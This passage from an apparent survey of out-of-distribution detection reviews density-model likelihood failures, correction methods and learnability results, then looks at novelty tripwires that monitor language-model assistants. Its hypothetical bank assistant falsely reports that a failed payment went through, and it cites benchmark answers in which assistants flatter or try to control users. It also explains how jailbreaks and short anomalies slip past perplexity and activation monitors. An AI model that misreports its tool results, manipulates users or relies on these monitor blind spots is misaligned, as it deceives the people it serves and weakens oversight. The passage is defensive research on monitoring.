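The weak point is the assumption about supports, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to photographs makes every possible image slightly probable, so the supports overlap. In practice, deep density models also spread some probability over the whole input space. The scores that engineers compute depend on the format of the data, whatever is true of a perfect model.

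Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector beats chance on every kind of anomaly. A detector gives each input a single score, and many different inputs share the same score. The proof uses this to construct a distribution of anomalies that the detector cannot distinguish from normal data. Each score occurs exactly as often among the anomalies as among normal inputs, but among inputs with the same score, some are more common than they are in the normal data. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of anomalies as of normal inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5.

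They illustrate this with a perfect model of two independent standard normal values, where the log-density depends only on an input's distance from the origin. Moving each point around its circle to the diagonal creates anomalies, so that (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The anomalies all lie on one line, which anyone would notice in a plot, but their likelihoods exactly match those of the original points. A score based on the difference between the two values would catch these anomalies but miss others.

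The missed anomalies may not be ones that anyone cares about. But the theorem means that an engineer cannot choose between scores without some idea of which anomalies are likely, and a tripwire for unforeseen failures is meant to work without that knowledge.

One response is to delay reducing the model's output to a single number. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a type of model that gives a separate likelihood for many subsets of the variables, and compare each likelihood's average over a batch with its expected value. They report better detection on tabular data and MNIST digits than the overall likelihood achieves. But the method judges batches rather than single inputs, and they acknowledge that two different distributions can still agree on every average.

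### Corrections for complexity and background

Other researchers set aside the question of perfect models and looked for a nuisance factor they could subtract. *Input complexity* identifies image compressibility as one such factor. Under models trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood and compressed size correlated at −0.90 to −0.96 across a pool of 12 datasets, depending on the model and the compression program. In a controlled test, the team averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood of the resulting images rose at each step.

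Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{n}-L(x)$$

A high score means a novel input. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model needs 3.5 bits per dimension to encode a normal photograph and the compressor needs 4.5, while for a house number they need 2.4 and 2.6. Likelihood alone would make the house number look more normal. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives −1.0 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number, so the house number correctly scores as more novel. The model has learned many patterns in photographs that a general-purpose compressor doesn't use, and far fewer in house numbers.

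A compressor implicitly defines a probability $2^{-nL(x)}$ for each image, so $S$ is the logarithm of a density ratio with the compressor as the background. The correction improved nearly every result for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Anomalies | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
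| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The gains are smallest where the anomalies most resemble the normal data. Even the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is inflated, because the team used the model's own training images as the normal inputs. Held-out CIFAR-10 images, which are not anomalies, scored 0.618 on the same test.

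The choice of compressor also matters. With clothing as the normal data and digits as the anomalies, Glow's corrected AUROC was 0.997 with the FLIF format, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three. The team sensibly suggests using the best available compressor, but JPEG2000's lead on SVHN means that this rule will not always give the best result. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the idea to diffusion models and reports results comparable to those of other leading methods based on generative models.

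Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn the background from the data instead. They assume that each input combines background, such as the black area around a piece of clothing, with meaningful content, and that the two are independent. They train one model on normal data and another on copies in which they have randomly replaced some of the values, typically 10% to 20%. The damage should destroy the content but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is

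$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the background model and a low value means a novel input. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels and only the content counts.

With PixelCNN++, the method raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In the clothing experiment, the share of black pixels correlated with likelihood at 0.85, and per-pixel maps confirmed that the ratio depended mostly on the objects.

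The team's test on bacterial DNA is closer to a real deployment. Their normal data were short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and their anomalies came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626 and depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely between bacteria. The ratio depended on this less and had an AUROC of 0.755. It beat all the other methods they tried, but its false positive rate was still 47% at a true positive rate of 80%.

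Ren and colleagues used other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose how much damage to apply. This is fair if future anomalies resemble past ones. They say simulated anomalies can serve the same purpose.

Neither correction is reliable on every model. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) applied both to a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction with PNG scored 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random noise, which plain likelihood detected perfectly. The ratio with a background model scored 0.265 on SVHN. They suggest that a variational autoencoder's likelihoods vary less between datasets because its narrow code discards information, so a correction can easily be too large.

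Their own score, regret, measures how much better the model could have done on a given input. They keep the decoder fixed, adjust the distribution over codes until it fits the input as well as possible, and measure the rise in the model's lower bound on log-likelihood. For familiar inputs, the encoder's initial distribution should already be close to the best one. Regret scored 0.875 on SVHN and 0.994 on noise, but only 0.714 on CelebA. It also needs a separate optimisation for every input, a drawback for a detector that has to keep up with live data.

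### Entropy and low-dimensional structure

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why subtracting a background can work. They use the same split of average log-likelihood into misfit $D$ and entropy that explained the results on tabular data. Only the misfit has anything to do with novelty. In a ratio between the model $P_\theta$ and a background model $B$, the entropy of the unfamiliar data $Q$ cancels:

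$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)-\log b(x)]=D(Q\,\|\,B)-D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The average ratio is therefore low for data that fit the background model better than the model of normal data. If an anomaly fits both models badly, its ratio could be almost anything, depending on the background model.

The same terms account for the earlier example with 3,072 standard normal values. The test data have about 2,129 nats less entropy than the normal data, which raises their likelihood, and a misfit of about 977 nats, which lowers it. The difference is the gain of roughly 1,150 nats, so in this case the typicality and entropy explanations describe the same calculation.

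*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers an explanation of how such regions arise. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways than complicated ones, so they have a low intrinsic dimension and fill very little volume. Suppose a model on a plane gives one millionth of its probability to a strip of length 1 and width one billionth, and almost all the rest to a square of side 1. The density on the strip is a thousand times the density in the square, but only one sample in a million will fall on the strip.

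The paper's detector therefore counts an input as normal only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both above set thresholds. This clearly outperformed likelihood alone, which supports the explanation. Different methods of estimating intrinsic dimension gave very different values for the same images, but the detector probably works anyway because it only needs to rank images by dimension. A simple but ordinary input, such as a photograph of clear sky, would presumably set off a false alarm.

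In an experiment on entropy, Kim and Yoon found that adding faint noise to images of house numbers removes the reversal. A deployed detector cannot add noise only to anomalies, because it has not yet identified them. Their method uses a pretrained network to extract features from each input and compares them with the features of stored normal examples. It then adds noise to the input in proportion to the difference and measures the likelihood of the noisy image. This restored the intended ordering across ten pairs of datasets.

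They then replaced the flow's input image with pure noise of the chosen strength, and the detector worked about as well as before. This is strong evidence that the flow's likelihood follows entropy much more than content. It also undermines the method as a use of likelihood, because if the flow never receives the image, all the information about novelty comes from the comparison of features, and an engineer could threshold that comparison directly.

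### Likelihood on learned representations

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, still use likelihood but compute it on an encoder's representations of images instead of on pixels. They argue that pixels are the wrong input space because pictures of the same object can have very different pixel values, while unrelated pictures with similar colours and textures have similar ones. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that groups images more by content. They trained a diffusion model only on the lists from normal images and used its log-likelihood as the score.

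The AUROC figures are averages over four collections of unfamiliar images, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the normal data. The best rival scores that also needed no labels were the distance to the nearest normal examples and Residual, which measures the part of a representation outside its main directions of variation. Residual is in effect PCA reconstruction error.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Best label-free rival |
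|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Swin, trained with labels | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-50d, trained with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

When the diffusion model also received the ViT classifier's predicted class, its AUROC rose to 0.964. The best earlier method, which also used the classifier's outputs, reached 0.962. Likelihood computed on representations can thus match the leading methods on large photographs, which likelihood computed on pixels had never come close to doing. Training the diffusion model took only about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which could then score 1,500 representations a second.

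The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. On MAE's representations, likelihood fell below chance for one of the four collections, photographs of plants and animals, with an AUROC of 0.414. In a test on microscope images, with healthy tissue as the normal data and tumours as the anomalies, likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on such images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

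The result is less encouraging for a tripwire than the top row suggests, because the ViT encoder had been trained on ImageNet-21K, which has some 21,000 classes. The encoder had therefore probably already learned features that distinguish many of the objects absent from the normal data. The microscope images show what can happen when the encoder has seen nothing like the inputs.

Ding and colleagues also trained density models of varying quality on DINOv2's representations. The models that fitted held-out normal data more closely were better at detecting anomalies, whereas on pixels a worse-fitting model sometimes detects them better. Improving the density model therefore seems worthwhile when the features are suitable.

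### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible. Typicality, entropy and intrinsic dimension all describe regions where density is high but total probability is very small, and an image's compressed size is a practical way to estimate whether it lies in such a region. The coordinate argument is consistent with all of them, since density is defined only relative to a choice of data format. So is the success of learned representations, because an encoder discards much of the fine detail that dominates a likelihood computed from pixels.

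The central disagreement is over the true density of house-number images under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is zero and the models are wrong, while on the typicality account it is high and the models are correct. Existing measurements cannot settle this, because both accounts predict that the models will assign high likelihoods to house numbers and that no house numbers will appear among the models' samples.

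An experiment would need normal images whose true density is known. Zhang and colleagues came close when they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained another Glow on its samples. But a Glow already assigns higher density to smooth images, so its density can't serve as an unbiased standard. A better source would be a program that renders scenes from a few random settings and adds a known amount of sensor noise, because researchers could then calculate any image's density by averaging over the settings.

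Researchers could choose the scenes so that house numbers have an extremely low true density, train ordinary models on the output, and see whether the reversal appears. If it did, that would show that estimation error alone can cause it, and repeating the test with more data and different networks would show whether the error shrinks as data grows or comes from the network's design. If the models ranked house numbers correctly, the case for typicality in real photographs would be much stronger. Even then, the true density of a house number under CIFAR-10 would remain unknown, because those photographs did not come from a program with known probabilities.

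## What counts as out of distribution for a foundation model

Premise 2 held in the image experiments because researchers designated one collection of pictures as normal and another as unfamiliar. A foundation model has no such predefined division. Its developers train it on a very broad mixture of data, and other people then adapt or prompt it for tasks the developers may never have considered.

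Researchers used the term "out of distribution" (OOD) loosely even for simpler models. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the usual definition, which covers any difference between two distributions, and distinguish four kinds of OOD data. They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary has become blurry for language models because their training text covers so much of the web.

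### Four possible references for one assistant

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant drafts letters to customers and schedules payments through a software tool. An engineer who wants a novelty tripwire for it could choose any of four reference distributions.

The broadest reference distribution is the pretraining text, from which the model learned to predict words. It includes almost every subject and style, including fraud and error messages, so very little is novel relative to it. It is also hard to use. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that companies often keep pretraining data private, and that even available datasets are too large for anyone to compute the statistics many detectors need.

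Developers use the post-training data, a much smaller set of examples, to turn the text predictor into an assistant and teach it what to refuse. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, define OOD relative to these data for their benchmark, MOOD. They concede that some of their test conversations are not OOD relative to pretraining, but argue that models learn most of their safe behaviour after pretraining. Because existing safety monitors have already seen vast collections of known failures, the team trained its own monitors on a restricted set that leaves some of those failures out.

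The bank's normal traffic, such as last month's conversations, fits the deployment most closely. But this traffic changes over time, partly because of the assistant. If staff find the assistant writes good complaint replies, they will ask for more of them. Because of this feedback, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the robustness of foundation models to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a fixed classifier.

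The last candidate is a written statement of intended use, which engineers of self-driving cars and aircraft call the operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish it from the training distribution and from the set of inputs that a model handles acceptably. An input can fall inside one of these and outside another. For their example, a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, they draw the training distribution inside the design domain because safety authorities recommend that engineers specify the domain first and then collect data to represent it.

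Developers of a language model usually collect the training data before an operator defines the intended use, which covers only a tiny part of that data. An input can therefore be ordinary relative to the training data but unrelated to the intended use.

Four inputs to the bank's assistant show how much the choice matters. The first three are modelled on MOOD's test sets:

- A clerk asks in Swahili for a politer version of a letter.
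- The payment tool returns an error, and the assistant tells the clerk that the payment went through.
- Someone hides a forbidden request inside a fictional court transcript. This is a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.
- Someone asks in plain business English for a letter telling a customer that her account is locked and that she must confirm her details by phone. The phone number belongs to a fraudster.

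| Input | Pretraining text | Post-training data | Bank's traffic | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili request | Familiar | Novel | Novel | Inside |
| Concealed tool error | Familiar | Novel | Depends on the log | Outside |
| Court-transcript jailbreak | Familiar | Novel | Novel | Outside |
| Fraudulent letter | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Outside |

These verdicts assume post-training data like MOOD's and a bank whose staff normally write in English. In MOOD's training data, calls to software tools always succeed, so a failed call is new relative to that data. The bank's log probably contains some failed calls. If the assistant has lied about failed calls before, the log also contains those lies, and a detector trained on the log would treat such lies as normal.

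Only the statement of use classifies all four inputs as the bank would want. But a novelty detector needs data, and the statement is a description. A person or another model has to read each conversation and judge whether it fits the description, and that judgment doesn't measure novelty.

Engineers can also change the reference after deployment. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they stop causing alarms. Adding 20 Swahili conversations was enough to remove most of the Swahili alarms from one of their detectors. This is practical, but it makes the reference depend on the reviewers' judgement. If they mistake a failure for a harmless oddity and add it, the detector will learn to accept it. Premise 2 can therefore hold for a language model, but only after someone has chosen a reference, and that choice determines many of the alarms.

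### Subject matter, surface form and purpose

An input can be unfamiliar in what it is about or in how it is written. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a 2021 paper on text classifiers, distinguishes semantic shift, a change in the features that bear on the correct label, from background shift, a change in the other features. Moving from film reviews to book reviews, for example, is a background shift, because both use much the same words of praise but the surrounding phrases differ. Researchers who work with images usually call background shift "covariate shift".

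A detector may catch background shift but miss semantic shift, or the reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports a test of background shift in which a classifier trained on one collection of reviews, SST, was given reviews from another, Yelp. Some detectors did worse than random guessing, probably because the Yelp reviews were longer and gave the classifier more clues, which made it more confident about them than about the SST reviews. The paper's own detector, which measures how smoothly a network transforms a text from layer to layer, did best on this test but less well on semantic shift.

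The Swahili request changes the surface form but keeps the same subject. The fraudulent letter has an ordinary form and subject, since banks write about locked accounts in this style every day. It differs only in its purpose, which may not appear in the text.

### Novelty and danger

Premise 3 links two properties that can vary separately. With the post-training data as the reference, the bank's examples fall into a table like this:

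| | The system copes | The system errs or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Everyday letter: no alarm | Fraudulent letter: missed |
| Novel input | Swahili request: false alarm | Jailbreak, concealed tool error: caught |

The premise amounts to a claim that the top right cell is nearly empty.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same separation for classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly,

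$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. A monitor should ideally reject everything outside the scope. OOD detection instead rejects everything outside the training distribution, in the hope that the two boundaries roughly coincide.

The inputs that are out of distribution (OOD) may not be the ones a model gets wrong. In one experiment, a network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. No particular brightness marks the point where the images become OOD. A monitor that rejected all the images at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, and a monitor that accepted all the originals would miss the 6.3% that the network misclassified.

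One study compared six monitors across 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets and two network designs. It found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify the best one for catching errors. The study recommended measuring how many errors a monitor catches. This is easy for a classifier with a labelled test set but harder for an assistant, because someone has to decide whether each long answer is wrong or harmful.

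A classifier will always mislabel a novel input if the correct label is not among those it can give. A language model has no fixed list of answers, so it may describe a frog correctly even if its post-training data never mentioned one.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that the usual detectors do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. The paper mainly criticizes detectors built on a classifier. Some measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the input's label.

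Feature-based detection fails when the classifier had no reason to learn the difference between the new inputs and its training classes. One network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then shown dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features largely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

The team also measured the best result any feature-based detector could achieve by training a simple classifier on features from both normal and OOD images. On a difficult set of unfamiliar object classes, this classifier had more than 5% error even when it used features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Practical detectors did worse because the most useful features depend on the kind of anomaly, and an engineer does not know in advance which to use.

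Relying on a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images can flag normal ones and miss unfamiliar ones. A normal photograph of several objects can split the classifier's probability between labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

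Researchers often recommend scoring novelty by the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little training data to settle its parameters. With unlimited normal data, this uncertainty would shrink to zero, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so better estimates of uncertainty would not remove the mismatch between uncertainty and novelty.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to generative models, including those that supply likelihoods. Suppose the normal data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread over 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will assign any given dog a likelihood about 100 times lower than any given cat. Those likelihoods correctly reflect how common each breed is, but they are useless for detecting other animals. The detector needs a coarser description of each input that keeps only the differences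 that matter, and Li and colleagues conclude that the user ultimately has to define what counts as OOD. The bank faces the same choice when it decides whether language should matter.

A proxy can be useful without measuring the thing itself. Guérin and colleagues point out that OOD detection is itself a proxy for detecting errors. A classifier's uncertainty may be the better measure for that purpose, since an operator may well want an alarm when a network assigns similar probabilities to two labels, even if the image is normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check for an aircraft landing system, which discards a prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the features the prediction should depend on.

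This reply refutes the claim that such detectors are useless, but it means their value has to be judged by testing them on realistic failures. Li and colleagues show that a proxy can work for only a narrow range of inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

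### When OOD detection is learnable

Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector works on every kind of anomaly, so theorists have asked which assumptions make detection possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems and identifies practical conditions under which those theorems do not apply. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more positive results by relaxing the definition of "learnable". Under the relaxed definition, a learner must eventually reach any desired accuracy as it sees more normal examples, but nobody has to be able to say beforehand how many it will need.

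| Assumption about normal and OOD inputs | Learnable in this sense? |
|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates the regions | Yes |
| The regions are separate, and one distribution has a density of known smoothness | Yes |
| The regions are separate, and the normal region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in general, in two or more dimensions |
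| The same, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes |

If engineers also know a limit on how widely the normal data spread, they can set in advance how many examples are enough for the second and third rows, but not for the last row.

Even when normal and OOD inputs never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. For example, if normal inputs are spread over the numbers from 0 to 1, except for one number that occurs only as an anomaly, no finite sample of normal inputs reveals which number it is. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case without overlap. With 10% anomalies, this limit is 9%, barely below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

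If the minimum distance between normal inputs and anomalies is known, a detector can accept only inputs that are closer than that to a normal example. It will then reject every anomaly and, with enough examples, accept nearly all normal inputs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, this may require far more examples than anyone could collect.

Every row of the table assumes that normal and OOD inputs never coincide. The fraudulent letter may break this assumption, because an honest clerk whose customer really is locked out could type the same request with a different phone number. If the detector cannot check the number, more data will not help it distinguish the two requests.

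### Unfamiliar wording and wrong answers

Two recent studies bear on premise 3 for language models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal distinction between true and false statements survives unfamiliar wording. They altered statements from four question collections by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. For each version they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. They also asked the models directly.

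One study measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. It tested this measure on OLMo, whose training text is public, by counting how often each six-token run in the statements appeared in that text. Across the versions of one collection of statements, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count, so statements with more common wording tended to have lower perplexity.

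On simple true-or-false statements in their original form, all three methods scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as perplexity rose, and the same pattern appeared in most of the ten models. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and nearly absent for Gemma 3 4B. For OLMo, using the word counts instead of perplexity gave the same result.

This supports premise 3, with some important exceptions. Translation badly reduced the probes' accuracy without measurably raising perplexity, so a perplexity tripwire would have missed it. Familiar topics were no safer, since the probes withstood changes to electrical engineering questions better than changes to US history questions, which had lower perplexity. This matters more for deployment than the comparison between two versions of one sentence, because a tripwire has to compare different inputs.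 Typos may remove information as well as make a statement unfamiliar, and a drop in a probe's accuracy does not prove that the model's answer would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues used OOD scores to detect wrong answers. They treated each step of text generation as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class, and adapted two scores from image classifiers. One score measures how far the model's internal state is from the point where another token would become the top choice. They averaged this distance over the whole answer and treated a small average as a sign of hallucination, which they define as any incorrect answer.

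On three sets of reasoning questions and two models, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 to 0.782, compared with 0.619 to 0.729 for the answer's perplexity. The advantage can shrink when answers are a few tokens long. An AUROC in this range could help decide which answers a person should check first, but many wrong answers would look as safe as correct ones.

The result is weaker evidence for premise 3 than the name "OOD score" suggests. The original scores compare an input with the average features of the training data, which nobody can compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replaced that average with a point calculated from the model's weights, where the model comes as close as possible to favouring no token over another. The adapted scores therefore do not compare the input with a reference distribution. They show that errors often accompany uncertainty, which can also arise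 on a familiar question.

### New inputs as ordinary work

The strongest conceptual argument against premise 3 is that people use general-purpose models because they handle new inputs. A clerk may ask an assistant for a letter about a situation that has never arisen before, and the assistant is valuable if it can write that letter well. Guérin and colleagues cite research finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between the training examples, so a useful network has to extrapolate somewhat from its training data.

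Training a model to detect novelty can make it worse at handling changes in familiar inputs. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. The second was better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in a changed style or quality fell by more than 10%. They recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a given change or report it. The bank's assistant should probably cope with Swahili.

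A familiar input can also lead to a harmful answer. Some of MOOD's test conversations pair ordinary prompts with answers in which the assistant flatters the user or tries to control them. A tripwire that scores only prompts can't catch these, but one that scores answers might. With the fraudulent letter, even the answer is ordinary, because it is a competent bank letter. The more closely it imitates the bank's usual style, the lower its novelty score will be.

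## How novelty scores perform on language models

A tripwire for a language model can score the text of a conversation or the numbers the model computes as it reads that text. Published results range from almost perfect detection to almost none. Differences between the scores explain only part of this range, because in some tests the harmful text also differs from the safe text in source and style.

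### Perplexity and the dilution problem

Perplexity is the exponential of average surprise per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word and its surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

To build a tripwire from this, engineers can train a model further (fine-tune it) on normal conversations, so that its probabilities reflect those conversations rather than all of its pretraining text. They then set a threshold using held-out normal conversations, as with any other novelty score.

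Averaging surprise per token can hide a short anomaly in a long text. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, each with a surprise of 2 nats. If ten of them, perhaps the sentence in which an assistant misreports a payment, have a surprise of 8 nats instead, the average rises only to (490 × 2 + 10 × 8)/500 = 2.12, and perplexity rises from about 7.4 to 8.3. If the averages of normal conversations follow a normal distribution around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure), a threshold that flags 1% of normal conversations lies near 2.47. The conversation would need about 40 of these 8-nat tokens to reach that threshold.

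Engineers could score a conversation by its least likely stretch instead of its average. But a model also gives low probability to names, numbers and typing errors, and long conversations contain more of them, so the threshold would have to rise. A false statement may also get a high probability. For example, "The payment went through" is a likely sentence in a bank's records, whether or not it is true.

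### Distance between hidden activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token it processes. To score novelty, engineers run normal conversations through the model, reduce each conversation's activations to a single list, and compute the mean and covariance of these lists. A new conversation's score is the Mahalanobis distance of its list from that mean, calculated with the same formula that others applied to an autoencoder's codes.

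Averaging over all the tokens is a common way to reduce them to a single list of numbers, but it can dilute an anomaly, just as it does for perplexity. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sequences of two tokens, each described by two numbers. Normal sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the sequences average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the normal from the anomalous.

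Their method learns which tokens to emphasise. For a learned direction $w$, it gives token $z_s$ the weight

$$a_s=\frac{e^{\beta w^Tz_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w^Tz_t}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along $w$. It then measures how far the weighted average lies along $w$ and compares this with the value for the training data. With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, a normal sequence has a value of about 1.93 and an anomalous one has a value of 0. The full method adds up the squared differences over many directions. With $\beta=0$, every token has the same weight, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

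Hofmann and colleagues tested these scores on a model that summarises BBC news articles. Some scores used the article and others used the summary that the model wrote. The AUROC figures were:

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity of summary | Mahalanobis, summary | Mahalanobis, article | AP-OOD, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.417 | 0.627 | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| Newsroom articles | 0.529 | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.985 |
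| Reddit posts | 0.826 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Samsum chat messages | 0.779 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

As a novelty score, perplexity ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good, depending on the text. A failure that earlier researchers observed in such models may partly explain this. Their summariser, trained on BBC articles, often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. A stock phrase like this is easy to predict, so the model's worst summaries may have had some of its lowest perplexities.

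AP-OOD's lead over Mahalanobis distance was largest on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which most resemble the normal data. It performed much worse on English-to-French translation. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, it accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method. A news summariser also has a far more clearly defined reference distribution than a general assistant.

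### Reconstruction error on activations

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations as it does images. Engineers would record the activations $a$ at some layer during normal conversations, train an autoencoder on them, and score new activations by their reconstruction error, $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$. There is little direct evidence on how well this detects misbehaviour in language models.

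Many researchers already train sparse autoencoders on language models' activations, though not to detect novelty. A sparse autoencoder's code has more entries than its input, but only a few can be non-zero at once, and researchers want each entry to stand for a recognisable concept. These networks also have a reconstruction error, which might serve as a ready-made novelty score.

Reconstruction error may rise too little on unfamiliar inputs to serve as an alarm. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on activations of Llama 3.1 8B from 1,024-token passages. On 8,192-token documents, the error over the last 1,024 tokens was only 12% higher than on the training data. Such a small increase is good for researchers who want to interpret long documents, but an alarm needs a larger one unless the error varies very little among ordinary texts.

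Sparse autoencoders can also have large errors on familiar input. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reviews evidence that much of their error is linearly predictable from the activations, which suggests that the autoencoders failed to learn some regular features. It also cites a finding that sparse autoencoders encode features for refusing a request when trained on chats, but not when trained on pretraining text. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text might therefore raise a false alarm on an ordinary refusal. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that the reconstruction objective does not explicitly guarantee how the learned features behave outside the training distribution. Bouman and Heskes found that ordinary autoencoders lack this guarantee too.

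Recent detectors built on sparse autoencoders mostly use the code and ignore the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier. Their detector, SAID, compares an image's code at each layer with the average code for the class that the classifier predicts. With ImageNet as the normal data and a vision transformer as the classifier, SAID's AUROC averaged 0.924 over eight collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) also score the pattern of activity in the code and state that they do not use reconstruction loss.

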